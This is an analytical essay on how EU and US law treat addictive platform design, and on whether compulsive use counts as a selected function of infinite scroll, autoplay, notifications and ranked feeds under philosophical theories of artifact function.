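In Europe, the European Commission brings the main cases under the Digital Services Act (DSA), without needing a jury or an injured plaintiff. The DSA requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the serious risks their services create. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

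On 6 February 2026 the Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok had broken this law. The case concerns TikTok's alleged failure to assess and reduce the risks of infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and personalised recommendations (Verfassungsblog, 2026). The Commission said TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how much time children spent on the app at night and how often people opened it. It also thought TikTok's screen-time tools were too easy to dismiss. It suggested that TikTok disable infinite scroll over time, add effective breaks and change its recommender system.

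TikTok called the findings false and meritless. They are preliminary, and TikTok can examine the evidence and reply before the Commission makes a final decision. The same procedure applies to the preliminary findings the Commission issued against Meta in July 2026.

The DSA's articles don't mention addictive design. DSA Observatory's *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under DSA* (2026) relies partly on recital 83, an explanatory passage at the start of the law, which mentions interface design that "may stimulate behavioural addictions". The word "may" makes this a test of risk. A Tilburg University abstract, *Beyond Transparency: The DSA Takes on Addictive Design*, describes the lack of stopping points in TikTok's feed as deliberate, but the Commission doesn't have to prove intent, because TikTok could break the law by failing to look for a problem it had created by accident.

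### The Digital Fairness Act

The Commission proposed a more specific rule, the Digital Fairness Act, on 11 November 2026. It would replace the EU's law on unfair commercial practices. It follows a September proposal for a law to protect children online, the KIDS Act. According to *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026), the two proposals are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions, the parts that create legal duties.

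Article 17 of the proposed Digital Fairness Act defines addictive features by their effect. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) writes in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that the article recognises that autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, engagement streaks and some interactions with AI can encourage compulsive or excessive use. Domínguez de Olazábal works for a digital rights group that wants stricter rules, but the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that opposes the proposal, describes the definition in the same way. A company therefore could not avoid the article by showing that it had added infinite scroll to save people a click.

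Companies would mostly have to give users a way to switch these features off. The Commission considered making them off by default for everyone but rejected the idea, partly because it might disrupt business models and people's experience of the services. In its consultation, 58% of those who supported EU action on addictive design wanted consumers to have to opt in. People who answer a consultation aren't a representative sample of the public, so this is weak evidence of what most users would choose.

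Domínguez de Olazábal fears a repeat of cookie banners, where companies turned a legal right to refuse into a series of tedious menus. An off switch can be a remedy, since a third of the people who tried Netflix without autoplay planned to keep autoplay off. But those people had already tried the alternative, and someone who has never used a feed that ends has less reason to look for the setting.

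The proposal would also make it easier to apply consumer law to free services. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) notes that the proposal counts continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision". A design that unfairly keeps someone scrolling could then break the law even if they never spend money.

A separate article prohibits interfaces that are "likely to deceive or manipulate" consumers. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that a breach of any new digital rule would automatically count as unfair, and that the Commission could impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. The relationship between the two articles is unsettled, so a company might still argue that an off switch makes its autoplay lawful even if autoplay manipulates people.

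None of this is law yet. The European Parliament and the member states' governments still have to take positions, and companies would have 12 months to comply after the act came into force.

ITIF (2026), the think tank's statement on the proposal, objects that a definition based on "compulsive" or "excessive" use could cover books and television. The objection is stronger against "excessive", which requires a standard for how much reading or scrolling is too much, than against "compulsive", which depends on what the person wanted. A novel that people stay up late to finish might also count as compulsive, but publishers don't usually test many versions of a novel on readers.

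### Purpose, knowledge, negligence and effect

The legal tests lead to different conclusions about the same feature. Suppose a company keeps autoplay because it raises viewing time, but viewers don't want much of the added time. The company might have wanted that result, known about it and kept autoplay anyway, or never checked.

| Test | Company wanted it | Company knew and carried on | Company never checked |
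|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Met | Not met | Not met |
| Knowledge | Met | Met | Not met |
| Negligence | Met | Met if a reasonable company would have acted | Met if a reasonable company would have checked |
| Failure to assess and reduce risk (DSA) | Met if it left the risk in place | Met if it left the risk in place | Met |
| Effect (proposed Article 17) | Met | Met | Met |

The table is simplified. A negligence claim also requires an injured person and proof that the product helped cause the injury, which took up much of the Los Angeles trial. Knowledge matters most in decisions about punitive damages and in deception cases. New Mexico's law, for instance, covers false statements that a company "knowingly" made.

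Neither of the 2026 verdicts required jurors to find that a company wanted people to be unable to stop, so the verdicts do not prove that Meta aimed to make Instagram addictive. In their federal complaint, the states accused Meta of setting out to "ensnare" young people, but that case settled before a jury could decide.

The tests that are easier to meet also tend to carry milder consequences. A jury that finds conscious disregard can add punitive damages, whereas a company covered by Article 17 would mainly have to add a setting. This seems sensible, because regulators can ask for an off switch without determining what anyone was thinking in 2015, while punishing people usually requires some evidence that they knew they were doing wrong.

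### The objection about editorial choices

Companies and some defenders of free speech argue that these cases punish platforms for deciding what to publish and how to arrange it. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court said that a platform engages in expression when it selects and orders other people's posts according to its own standards, much as a newspaper editor does. Separately, Section 230 generally prevents courts from treating a website as the publisher of what its users post. The companies and their defenders also argue that infinite scroll is harmless if the posts are dull, because people keep scrolling for the content. On this view, a lawsuit about scrolling is in effect a lawsuit about content.

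The plaintiffs reply that they are suing over how the product delivers posts, whatever the posts contain. A feed with a "load more" button can show the same items in the same order as one with infinite scroll. People would not use either feed without the posts, but they can still object to a design that makes it hard to leave. The judge instructed the Los Angeles jury not to hold the companies liable for content that other people had posted.

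This reply is persuasive for autoplay and infinite scroll but weaker for ranking, since choosing which post comes first is close to what an editor does. Even for ranking, the Supreme Court left open the question of feeds whose algorithms respond solely to how users behave online, and a feed that ranks by predicted watch time may be closer to that description than to a newspaper's front page. But most feeds also apply rules about content, so courts will find it hard to separate responses to user behavior from editorial choices.

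American judges have treated the distinction between design and content as difficult. In November 2023 Judge Gonzalez Rogers ruled that Section 230 barred private plaintiffs from claiming that a product was defective because it had an endless feed, no default limits on session length, or no blocks on use at certain times of day. She let them pursue other claims, including some about parental controls and failures to warn. Less than three years later, she approved a settlement in which Meta accepted daily limits and a nighttime block.

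In *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*, Jackson (2026) reports the criticism that the states won concessions from Meta that would not have survived constitutional review if a law or a court had imposed them. Meta can look after its own interests, but teenagers who want to read or post after midnight had no say in the agreement, and Meta can't waive their right to do so. The parental override partly addresses this concern for families who agree about the rules, but it doesn't help a teenager whose parents would object to what the teenager is reading.

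## Whether compulsive use is a selected function

The juries and regulators didn't have to decide why companies kept infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and ranked feeds. Answering that question requires both evidence about the companies' decisions and a view about what makes an effect a function. Under the selected-effects account, a thing's function is the effect that explains why it persisted. This account is popular for organs such as hearts, but it has several rivals for things that people make, and they give different answers about whether compulsive use is a function.

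### What makes an effect an artifact's function

The obvious rival view is that an artifact's function is whatever its designer intended it to do. In *Technical Functions*, the Dutch philosophers of technology Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas (2010) defend a refined version of this view, with a broad notion of who counts as a designer. For the telephone, they include Alexander Graham Bell, who developed it to help people who were hard of hearing, the engineers who adapted it for general communication, and the parents who used a phone to listen in on a sleeping child.

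In *Produced to Use*, Houkes and Vermaas (2009) start from "use plans", series of actions that someone takes to reach a goal, such as filling a percolator with water and coffee grounds to make coffee. On their account, a person can justifiably treat a capacity of an object as its function if they believe that the object has the capacity and that the plan works partly because of it. They need grounds for these beliefs, and they must either have learned the plan and the beliefs from a designer or have passed them on to others. Cars transport people and make noise, but only transport is a function, because the plan for using a car doesn't depend on the noise.

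A feed belongs to at least two use plans. The reader plans to see what is new, and under that plan infinite scroll has the function of fetching more posts. The company plans to hold people's attention and sell some of it to advertisers, and under that plan infinite scroll may have the function of increasing the time people spend on the feed. Houkes and Vermaas accept that the same object can have different functions under different plans. For example, the same aspirin tablet is a painkiller in one plan and a blood thinner in another.

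On this theory, compulsive use would be a function only if people at the company believed their plan worked partly because users found it hard to stop. Sean Parker's account of early Facebook comes close to describing such a belief, but a manager who sees only that users spent more minutes on the product doesn't hold it.

A designer's competence also matters to an artifact's function. De Ridder (2006), in *The (Alleged) Inherent Normativity of Technological Explanations*, imagines a mad designer who sets out to build a spacecraft from matchsticks. The designer's intention does not make the result a spacecraft. De Ridder thinks that a competent designer with good grounds for their beliefs about an artifact can fix its function, and so can users once a new use becomes standard. Companies that run A/B tests easily have such grounds, at least for believing that a feature increases the time users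 spend.

Reproduction theories such as Millikan's base functions on a history of copying, so a thing can have a function without anyone having the right beliefs. Crawford Elder similarly treats many artifacts as members of "copied kinds", which owe their shared features to such a history. Beth Preston agrees that copying matters, but argues in *Biological and cultural proper functions in comparative perspective* that selection does not pick out the right functions, and that philosophers should look instead at how people reproduce and use things.

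Someone might agree with Preston because of an example in *A Dual-Aspect Theory of Artifact Function*, where Artiga says that his umbrella would have exactly the same function if no other type had ever existed. If that is right, what matters is why companies keep building infinite scroll, not whether it ever beat numbered pages in a test. If a new app has infinite scroll because users expect it, then meeting that expectation helps explain why the app has it, but the extra minutes users spend scrolling may not.

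Reproduction theories have trouble with novelty. The first zipper was for fastening clothes, even though it was not a copy of anything that had fastened them, and Microsoft's first endless page of images was likewise for saving clicks. Vermaas and Houkes raised innovation as an objection to reproduction theories in 2003. Preston replied in *Of marigold beer* (2003) that theories like theirs, which rely on intentions and leave out reproduction, fail another of Vermaas and Houkes's own requirements. The corresponding requirement in the list they later published is that a theory must distinguish a thing's lasting functions from its accidental ones.

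Artiga combines both ideas. In a paradigm case, people have reproduced an artifact because of an effect, and someone with control over it also intends that effect. If only one condition holds, the effect is still a function, but a marginal one. A totem pole may strengthen a group's sense of identity even if nobody in the group intends it to, and Artiga counts this as a function if it explains why people keep making totem poles. Compulsive use that companies unknowingly preserved would also be a marginal function.

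By contrast, *Functional Analysis* (Cummins, 1975) defines a part's function without reference to history, as what the part contributes to some capacity of the system that contains it. On an assembly line, each worker's function is the task that helps explain how the line makes its product. An explanation of how a social media company can sell so many hours of attention might have to include the fact that some users can't easily stop. Compulsive use would then have a function in the company's business today, even if it had played no part in any decision. It might have no function in an explanation of how the same site spreads news of a flood.

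Cummins wanted to explain how a system works, not why it has the parts it has. He doubted that an artifact's actual performance could explain its presence. At most, he argued, the designer's *belief* that a part will do something explains why the part is there. The closest he came to an exception was a designer who sees something similar doing the job in a similar system, comes to believe that it will work, and installs it.

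Companies that run A/B tests try a feature on some of their users, form a belief about what it does, and install it for the rest, thousands of times a year. The feature's real effects produce that belief, so they help explain why the feature is there. But the belief is only that users spent more minutes on the product. Compulsive use may have contributed to that increase, and so to the belief, without being part of what the team believes.

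Justin Garson's theory fits these tests best, although he offers it for biology. In *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function* (2016), he argues that selection can give a thing a function without any copying. For instance, two nerve cells may connect to the same target, and the more active connection may displace the other. The surviving connection then has the function of doing whatever caused it to survive. Similarly, when a company keeps one version of a feed and removes another, the version it keeps can acquire a function even if no later version descends from it.

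Critics objected that this gives functions to rocks. Soft rocks on a beach wear away while hard ones remain, but nobody thinks hardness has the function of resisting waves. In a 2024 revision, Garson requires the competing things to form a population whose members affect one another's prospects by drawing on the same resources. Two versions of a feed don't affect each other during a well-run test, since each has its own users. But they compete for a single place in the product once the test ends, which is probably enough to meet Garson's requirement. Two unrelated features that could both stay are more like the rocks, because neither has to displace the other.

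*Theories of Technical Functions* argues that straightforward combinations of the intentional, causal-role and evolutionist accounts keep the old drawbacks or add new ones. But Garson's account has a clear advantage over the others for explaining why companies kept certain features, because it applies to a decision between two versions and doesn't make a feature's function depend on what anyone at the company understood.

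### The arguments for and against

The argument for calling compulsive use a selected function is that it can help explain why a feature is still there. Suppose a team keeps a feature because it raised viewing time, and part of the increase came from people who had meant to stop. Their difficulty in stopping contributed to the increase that led the team to keep the feature.

The opposing argument is that the test counted minutes of any kind. The team would have kept the feature just as readily if the same rise had come from delighted viewers. On this view, the feature passed because it added minutes, and compulsion came along with them, just as Sober's toy sorted balls by size and thereby also sorted them by colour.

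But a ball's colour has no effect on how far it drops, whereas failing to stop watching increases viewing time. Someone who meant to close the app at ten o'clock and is still watching at eleven has added an hour to the total.

A defender of the side-effect view can accept this and reply that compulsive minutes raise the total only because they are minutes. If each were replaced by a minute that somebody wanted, the test result would be the same, so their being compulsive made no difference to it.

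The two sides are imagining different interventions. One removes the compulsive minutes and the other replaces them. Let W be the wanted minutes that a feature adds for the average user and C the compulsive ones, and suppose the company keeps the feature if

aW + bC ≥ threshold

Suppose a test gives each wanted minute a weight of a and each compulsive minute a weight of b. Removing compulsive minutes changes the score if b is above zero, but replacing them with wanted minutes changes it only if a and b differ. In a test that counts all minutes equally, a and b are both 1, so removal lowers the score and replacement leaves it the same. If compulsion, like colour, had no effect on the result, b would be zero. A company that valued compulsive minutes for their own sake would have b greater than a, while one that discounted time people regretted would have b less than a. Biologists similarly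 use regression to separate selection on one trait from selection on another that tends to accompany it.

Removal is a better test of function than replacement, because a replacement test would rule out functions that nobody doubts. Cummins points out that artificial pumps can keep a vertebrate's blood moving. An animal with a perfect substitute would be just as healthy, but pumping blood is still the heart's function. Similarly, compulsive minutes may have played a part even though minutes that users wanted to spend would have served the company equally well.

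So compulsive use can be a selected function even when the test counts only minutes. The side-effect view is right about the narrower claim that such a test doesn't show a preference for compulsion over other ways of filling the same time. People who say a company "selected for addiction" often seem to mean that it had this preference, and they need more evidence than a rise in minutes.

The equation also leaves out time. Compulsive minutes may count fully in a two-week test but drive users away over the next year. In a long enough test, b could fall below a, or even zero, and the company would be selecting against compulsive use. Facebook's year-long notification test, in which users who got fewer notifications eventually used the site more, may be an example, though annoyance is at least as good an explanation.

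### Splitting the test gain

The invented video app gained 0.6 minutes a day per user from its new ordering, in a test with a million people in each group. Suppose it could tell which minutes were compulsive. It finds that 5% of users gained 9 minutes each that they had been trying not to spend:

0.05 × 9 = 0.45 minutes per user

The other 95% supplied the remaining 0.15, or a little over nine seconds each, and were content to do so. Compulsive use therefore accounts for three-quarters of the gain. Yet the wanted minutes would have produced a statistically significant result alone:

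z = 0.15 / 0.064 ≈ 2.4

Without the compulsive minutes, the app would have kept the ordering if it keeps any change with a significant gain, but dropped it if it keeps only changes that add at least 0.2 minutes. The next table adds a stricter threshold and a smaller test, and shows what would have happened without the *wanted* minutes. It ignores chance differences between the measured and true gains.

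| Rule for keeping the change | Whole gain (0.60) | Wanted minutes only (0.15) | Compulsive minutes only (0.45) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant with 1,000,000 users per group | Keep (z = 9.4) | Keep (z = 2.4) | Keep (z = 7.1) |
| At least 0.2 minutes | Keep | Drop | Keep |
| At least 0.5 minutes | Keep | Drop | Drop |
| Significant with 100,000 users per group | Keep (z = 3.0) | Drop (z = 0.7) | Keep (z = 2.2) |

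The top row is a problem for the view that an effect explains a decision only if the decision would have gone the other way without it. The company would have kept the ordering if it had gained only the compulsive minutes or only the wanted minutes, so by this standard neither kind explains the decision. But together they make up the entire gain, and something must explain why the ordering passed.

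The bottom row has a different problem. Under the strict standard, the ordering's function depends on the size of the company's test, which is strange. The users and the ordering are the same as in the top row, but the test has a tenth as many people. Compulsive use now counts as part of the ordering's function, but would stop counting if the company ran a larger test.

Both problems favour the looser standard, which counts an effect as part of the explanation if it contributed to the result. By that standard, compulsive use is part of the ordering's selected function under every rule in the table. The strict standard is still useful for determining whether compulsive use was decisive. A company could be right that it would have launched the new ordering without the compulsive use, even if its critics were also right that most of the gain came from people who were trying to leave.

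Because of chance variation, a test of this size would have found a true gain of only 0.15 minutes significant about two times in three. The compulsive minutes made a significant result nearly certain, so they made the launch more likely even in the case where, according to the table, the company would have launched without them.

Companies also choose between rival changes. Suppose another team had an ordering that added 0.3 minutes, all of them wanted, and the app had room for only one ordering. The ordering with the compulsive minutes would win by 0.6 to 0.3, but without them it would lose by 0.15 to 0.3. If companies launch whichever version scores highest, compulsive use can therefore decide the winner even when both versions would pass any reasonable threshold. Nobody looking at the winning ordering's test would notice this, because the test doesn't include the better alternative.

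### One history, several descriptions

People who agreed on the numbers could still describe the same history as selection for revenue, for time spent or for compulsive use, because a feature that kept people watching, including some who were trying to stop, also showed them more ads.

Philosophers discuss a version of this problem involving frogs. In 1959 the neuroscientist Jerome Lettvin and colleagues described cells in the frog's eye that respond to small dark moving things. Around a pond these are mostly flies, and the frog snaps at them, but it will also snap at a lead pellet. We could say that the frog mistook the pellet for a fly, or that it correctly detected a small dark moving thing that happened not to be a fly. The frog's ancestors survived by snapping at things that fitted both descriptions, so Jerry Fodor argued that their history couldn't show which description was right.

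Millikan asks what the rest of the frog needs from the signal. Its stomach needs food, so the signal is about food, and signaling in response to a pellet is an error. Neander instead asks what the cells themselves respond to. They respond to size, darkness and movement but cannot respond to nutritional value, so their function is to detect small, dark, moving things.

Neander also pointed out that functions can form a chain. In her example, a change in an antelope's haemoglobin lets it take up more oxygen, which lets it live on higher ground, which helps it leave descendants. The change was selected for each of these effects, and it produces the later ones by producing the earlier ones. She thought the first effect gave the most specific description of what the trait does. The philosophers Richard Goode and Paul Griffiths replied that the descriptions don't compete, because biologists use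 them to answer different questions.

Infinite scroll has a similar chain of effects. It removes a stopping point, which keeps people on the site, so the company can show more ads and bring in money. Removing the stopping point would be its most specific function on Neander's approach. Millikan's approach would focus on what the company needs to keep going, which for most of these companies is revenue.

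Time spent and revenue can be told apart as selected ends because companies have sometimes had to choose between them. In late 2017, Facebook gave up hours of viral video viewing that its old metric had counted but that earned the company little. YouTube did the reverse in 2012, when it put watch time ahead of immediate advertising revenue. Both companies expected to profit eventually, so revenue better describes their long-run aim, but time better describes what YouTube's tests rewarded.

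Compulsive use fits less neatly into the chain because it is a share of the time users spend, not a further step that all of that time leads to. A better comparison is a frog that eats both houseflies and bluebottles and can't tell them apart. One would say that its eye is for finding flies, not bluebottles in particular. But if bluebottles had made up three-quarters of its ancestors' diet, they would explain most of why those ancestors survived.

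If a test counted only minutes, "selection for time" is the most accurate short description, even if much of the added time was compulsive. "Selection for compulsive use" would be accurate if the process had singled out compulsive minutes. For instance, a team might have proposed features aimed at users who struggle to stop, or a ranking system might have learned to identify those users and serve them differently.

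### Whose aims count

Any claim about the "intended function" of infinite scroll has to specify whose intention is meant. Its best-known inventor wanted to save people a click, the engineers who added it to a given app may have been copying a competitor, and the managers who approved it may have wanted more viewing time.

Artiga's requirement of control is a sensible way to decide whose intentions count. Someone sitting at home can't give the Eiffel Tower the function of a giant bird's nest just by deciding it has that function, because they have no control over it. Aza Raskin's aims helped determine what Humanized's news reader was for. But he had no control over Instagram, so neither his good intentions nor his regret helps determine what its feed is for.

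The engineer who designs a feature and the manager who approves it may both have control over it. An engineer might add autoplay to save viewers from looking for the remote, and a manager might approve it because viewing time rose. The engineer's aim explains the feature's form, but the manager's aim matters more in explaining why the company kept it.

It is harder to credit a company with an aim, since its staff disagree and leave. The nearest equivalent is its rule for deciding which product changes to keep, which outlasts the people who wrote it and applies to cases nobody has discussed. Cristos Goodrow's remark that YouTube never did anything without measuring the effect on watch time is therefore better evidence of YouTube's aim in those years than any one engineer's motive would be. The remark is evidence that YouTube aimed to increase watching, but not that it aimed to keep people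 against their wishes.

Knowledge of an effect complicates this, because Artiga thinks that purposely leaving something alone can give it a function. If he knows that some plants in his garden trigger his neighbour's allergy and deliberately doesn't cut them, they acquire the function of annoying the neighbour. The example is convincing if he leaves the plants *in order to* annoy. A gardener who feels bad about the allergy but keeps the plants because they are pretty has a different aim. He would be relieved if the neighbour were cured, whereas the spiteful gardener would be disappointed.

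The same question applies to a company that keeps autoplay after learning that many viewers struggle to stop. If those viewers suddenly found stopping easy, would its managers be relieved, or would they look for a way to get the lost viewing time back? Managers with a viewing-time target would probably want it back. But they might be happy to get it from better programmes, so wanting the time back doesn't show that they want viewers to be unable to stop.

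The clearest sign that a company intends compulsive use, and doesn't merely know about it, would be that it rejected a remedy because the remedy worked. Suppose a team finds that a reminder helps people leave when they want to, and managers reject it because people would spend too much less time on the platform. The managers are then knowingly counting on compulsive use to meet their target, which satisfies the belief condition in Houkes and Vermaas's theory even if no one says so. The public documents include remedies that barely worked and remedies for other problems, but no clear case of this kind.

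In ordinary speech, people often call a harm intentional even when it was nobody's aim. In a 2003 experiment, the philosopher Joshua Knobe told people about a company chairman who starts a profitable programme knowing that it will harm the environment, and who says he doesn't care about that at all. Of these people, 82% said he harmed the environment intentionally. When the programme would instead help the environment and the chairman cared just as little, only 23% said he helped it intentionally. His motive was profit in both versions. People who say that Meta "intentionally" addicted its users may likewise be judging a harm the company was willing to cause. That can be a fair judgement, but it is weak evidence of what the company was trying to achieve.

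### Infinite scroll

Infinite scroll had two documented aims from early on, saving clicks and keeping people reading. Keeping people reading is probably also a selected function at companies that tested it, since a feed that reduced engagement would have been hard to defend at a company that judged changes by it. This is an inference from how such companies generally behaved, because the published evidence doesn't include a test in which a social media company compared an endless feed with one that had stopping points and kept the endless one because people spent more time on it.

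By 2015, infinite scroll was the normal way to build a feed, and the designers of some new apps might not have considered anything else. In that case, the company didn't select it over an alternative, and the best explanation for the feature is that the designers copied other apps.

Compulsive use has therefore not been shown to be a selected function of infinite scroll, and the case for it is weaker than the feature's reputation suggests. The mechanism is plausible, but the direct evidence comes from one small laboratory study. To test this, researchers would need a long trial of feeds with stopping points, as well as the original launch tests, where they exist.

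### Autoplay

The evidence is better for autoplay, because outsiders have switched it off on Netflix and measured the result. Facebook's message to advertisers also shows that one aim of its own autoplay was to increase use.

Autoplay adds so much viewing that Netflix would probably have launched it even without compulsive use. A third of the people who tried Netflix without autoplay planned to leave it off. If, as a rough guess, a third of the 21 minutes a day it added were also unwanted, the other 14 would equal 28% of what participants normally watched. Netflix celebrates gains of 1%, so it would have launched autoplay for a fraction of that. Even if nine-tenths of the added time were unwanted, about two wanted minutes a day would remain.

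On the looser standard, compulsive use is still part of autoplay's selected function if Netflix kept autoplay because it added viewing. On the strict standard, it is a side effect unless nearly all the added viewing was compulsive. The guess about how many minutes were wanted is weak because people's plans for the autoplay setting don't show how they felt about each episode. The experiment was also small and took place 11 years after Netflix introduced autoplay. Netflix's own tests from 2012 would show what the company knew when it made its decision, and surveying viewers as each unrequested episode began could separate the minutes they wanted from the rest.

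### Notifications

Companies usually send notifications to bring people back. The testimony that Instagram aims for more sessions suggests that the company still keeps notifications partly because they produce return visits. A count of sessions includes visits that users did not want to make.

But Facebook's year-long test and Instagram's later cuts both suggest that over longer periods the companies were selecting for notifications that bring people back without driving them to switch notifications off. This probably removes some of the most irritating ones, though it wouldn't remove one that a person can't resist and doesn't find irritating enough to block, such as news that somebody has commented on their photo.

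Notifications are therefore a good example of selection for return visits, but no public estimate separates compulsive visits, which people had been trying to avoid, from visits they were glad to make. A company could estimate this by letting a random group of users choose in advance which kinds of notification they want each day, then counting how many fewer visits they make than other users.

### Ranked feeds

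Ranking has the clearest history of selection by engagement, since Facebook dropped a chronological ordering in 2013 when engagement fell. It also depends more directly on what people find hard to resist, because it uses their habits as data to predict what they will do, whereas a designer could build infinite scroll without considering those habits.

As with autoplay, the size of the effect makes it less likely that compulsive use was decisive for ranking as a whole. Facebook's 2020 tests suggest that ranking adds 20 of every 100 minutes people spend on Facebook. If 31% of those 20 minutes were due to poor self-control, the share found in the payment experiment, ranking would still add about 14 minutes without them. The share could well be higher for the minutes that ranking adds, since Twitter's ranking increased the time people spent while barely improving how they rated the tweets. But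 it would have to be close to 100% for Facebook to have preferred a chronological feed.

Compulsive use is more likely to have been decisive in the thousands of small adjustments to ranking than anywhere else in the history of these features. A change that adds a few seconds a day can pass or fail because of a small group of users, as the invented ordering did under the 0.2-minute rule. If compulsive minutes are easier to gain than wanted ones, many small decisions could favour changes that add compulsive minutes, even though no single decision looks important and the feed would have existed anyway.

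Compulsive use is likely a selected function, but this remains unconfirmed because nobody outside the companies has seen the launched and rejected versions alongside a measure of compulsive use. The companies may already have much of the necessary data. Instagram, TikTok and YouTube all let people set reminders or limits for themselves. A company could review several years of ranking tests and check whether the versions it launched made people override their own limits more often than the versions it rejected. If they did, even among versions that added the same amount of time people wanted to spend, compulsive use would have helped determine which versions the company launched.
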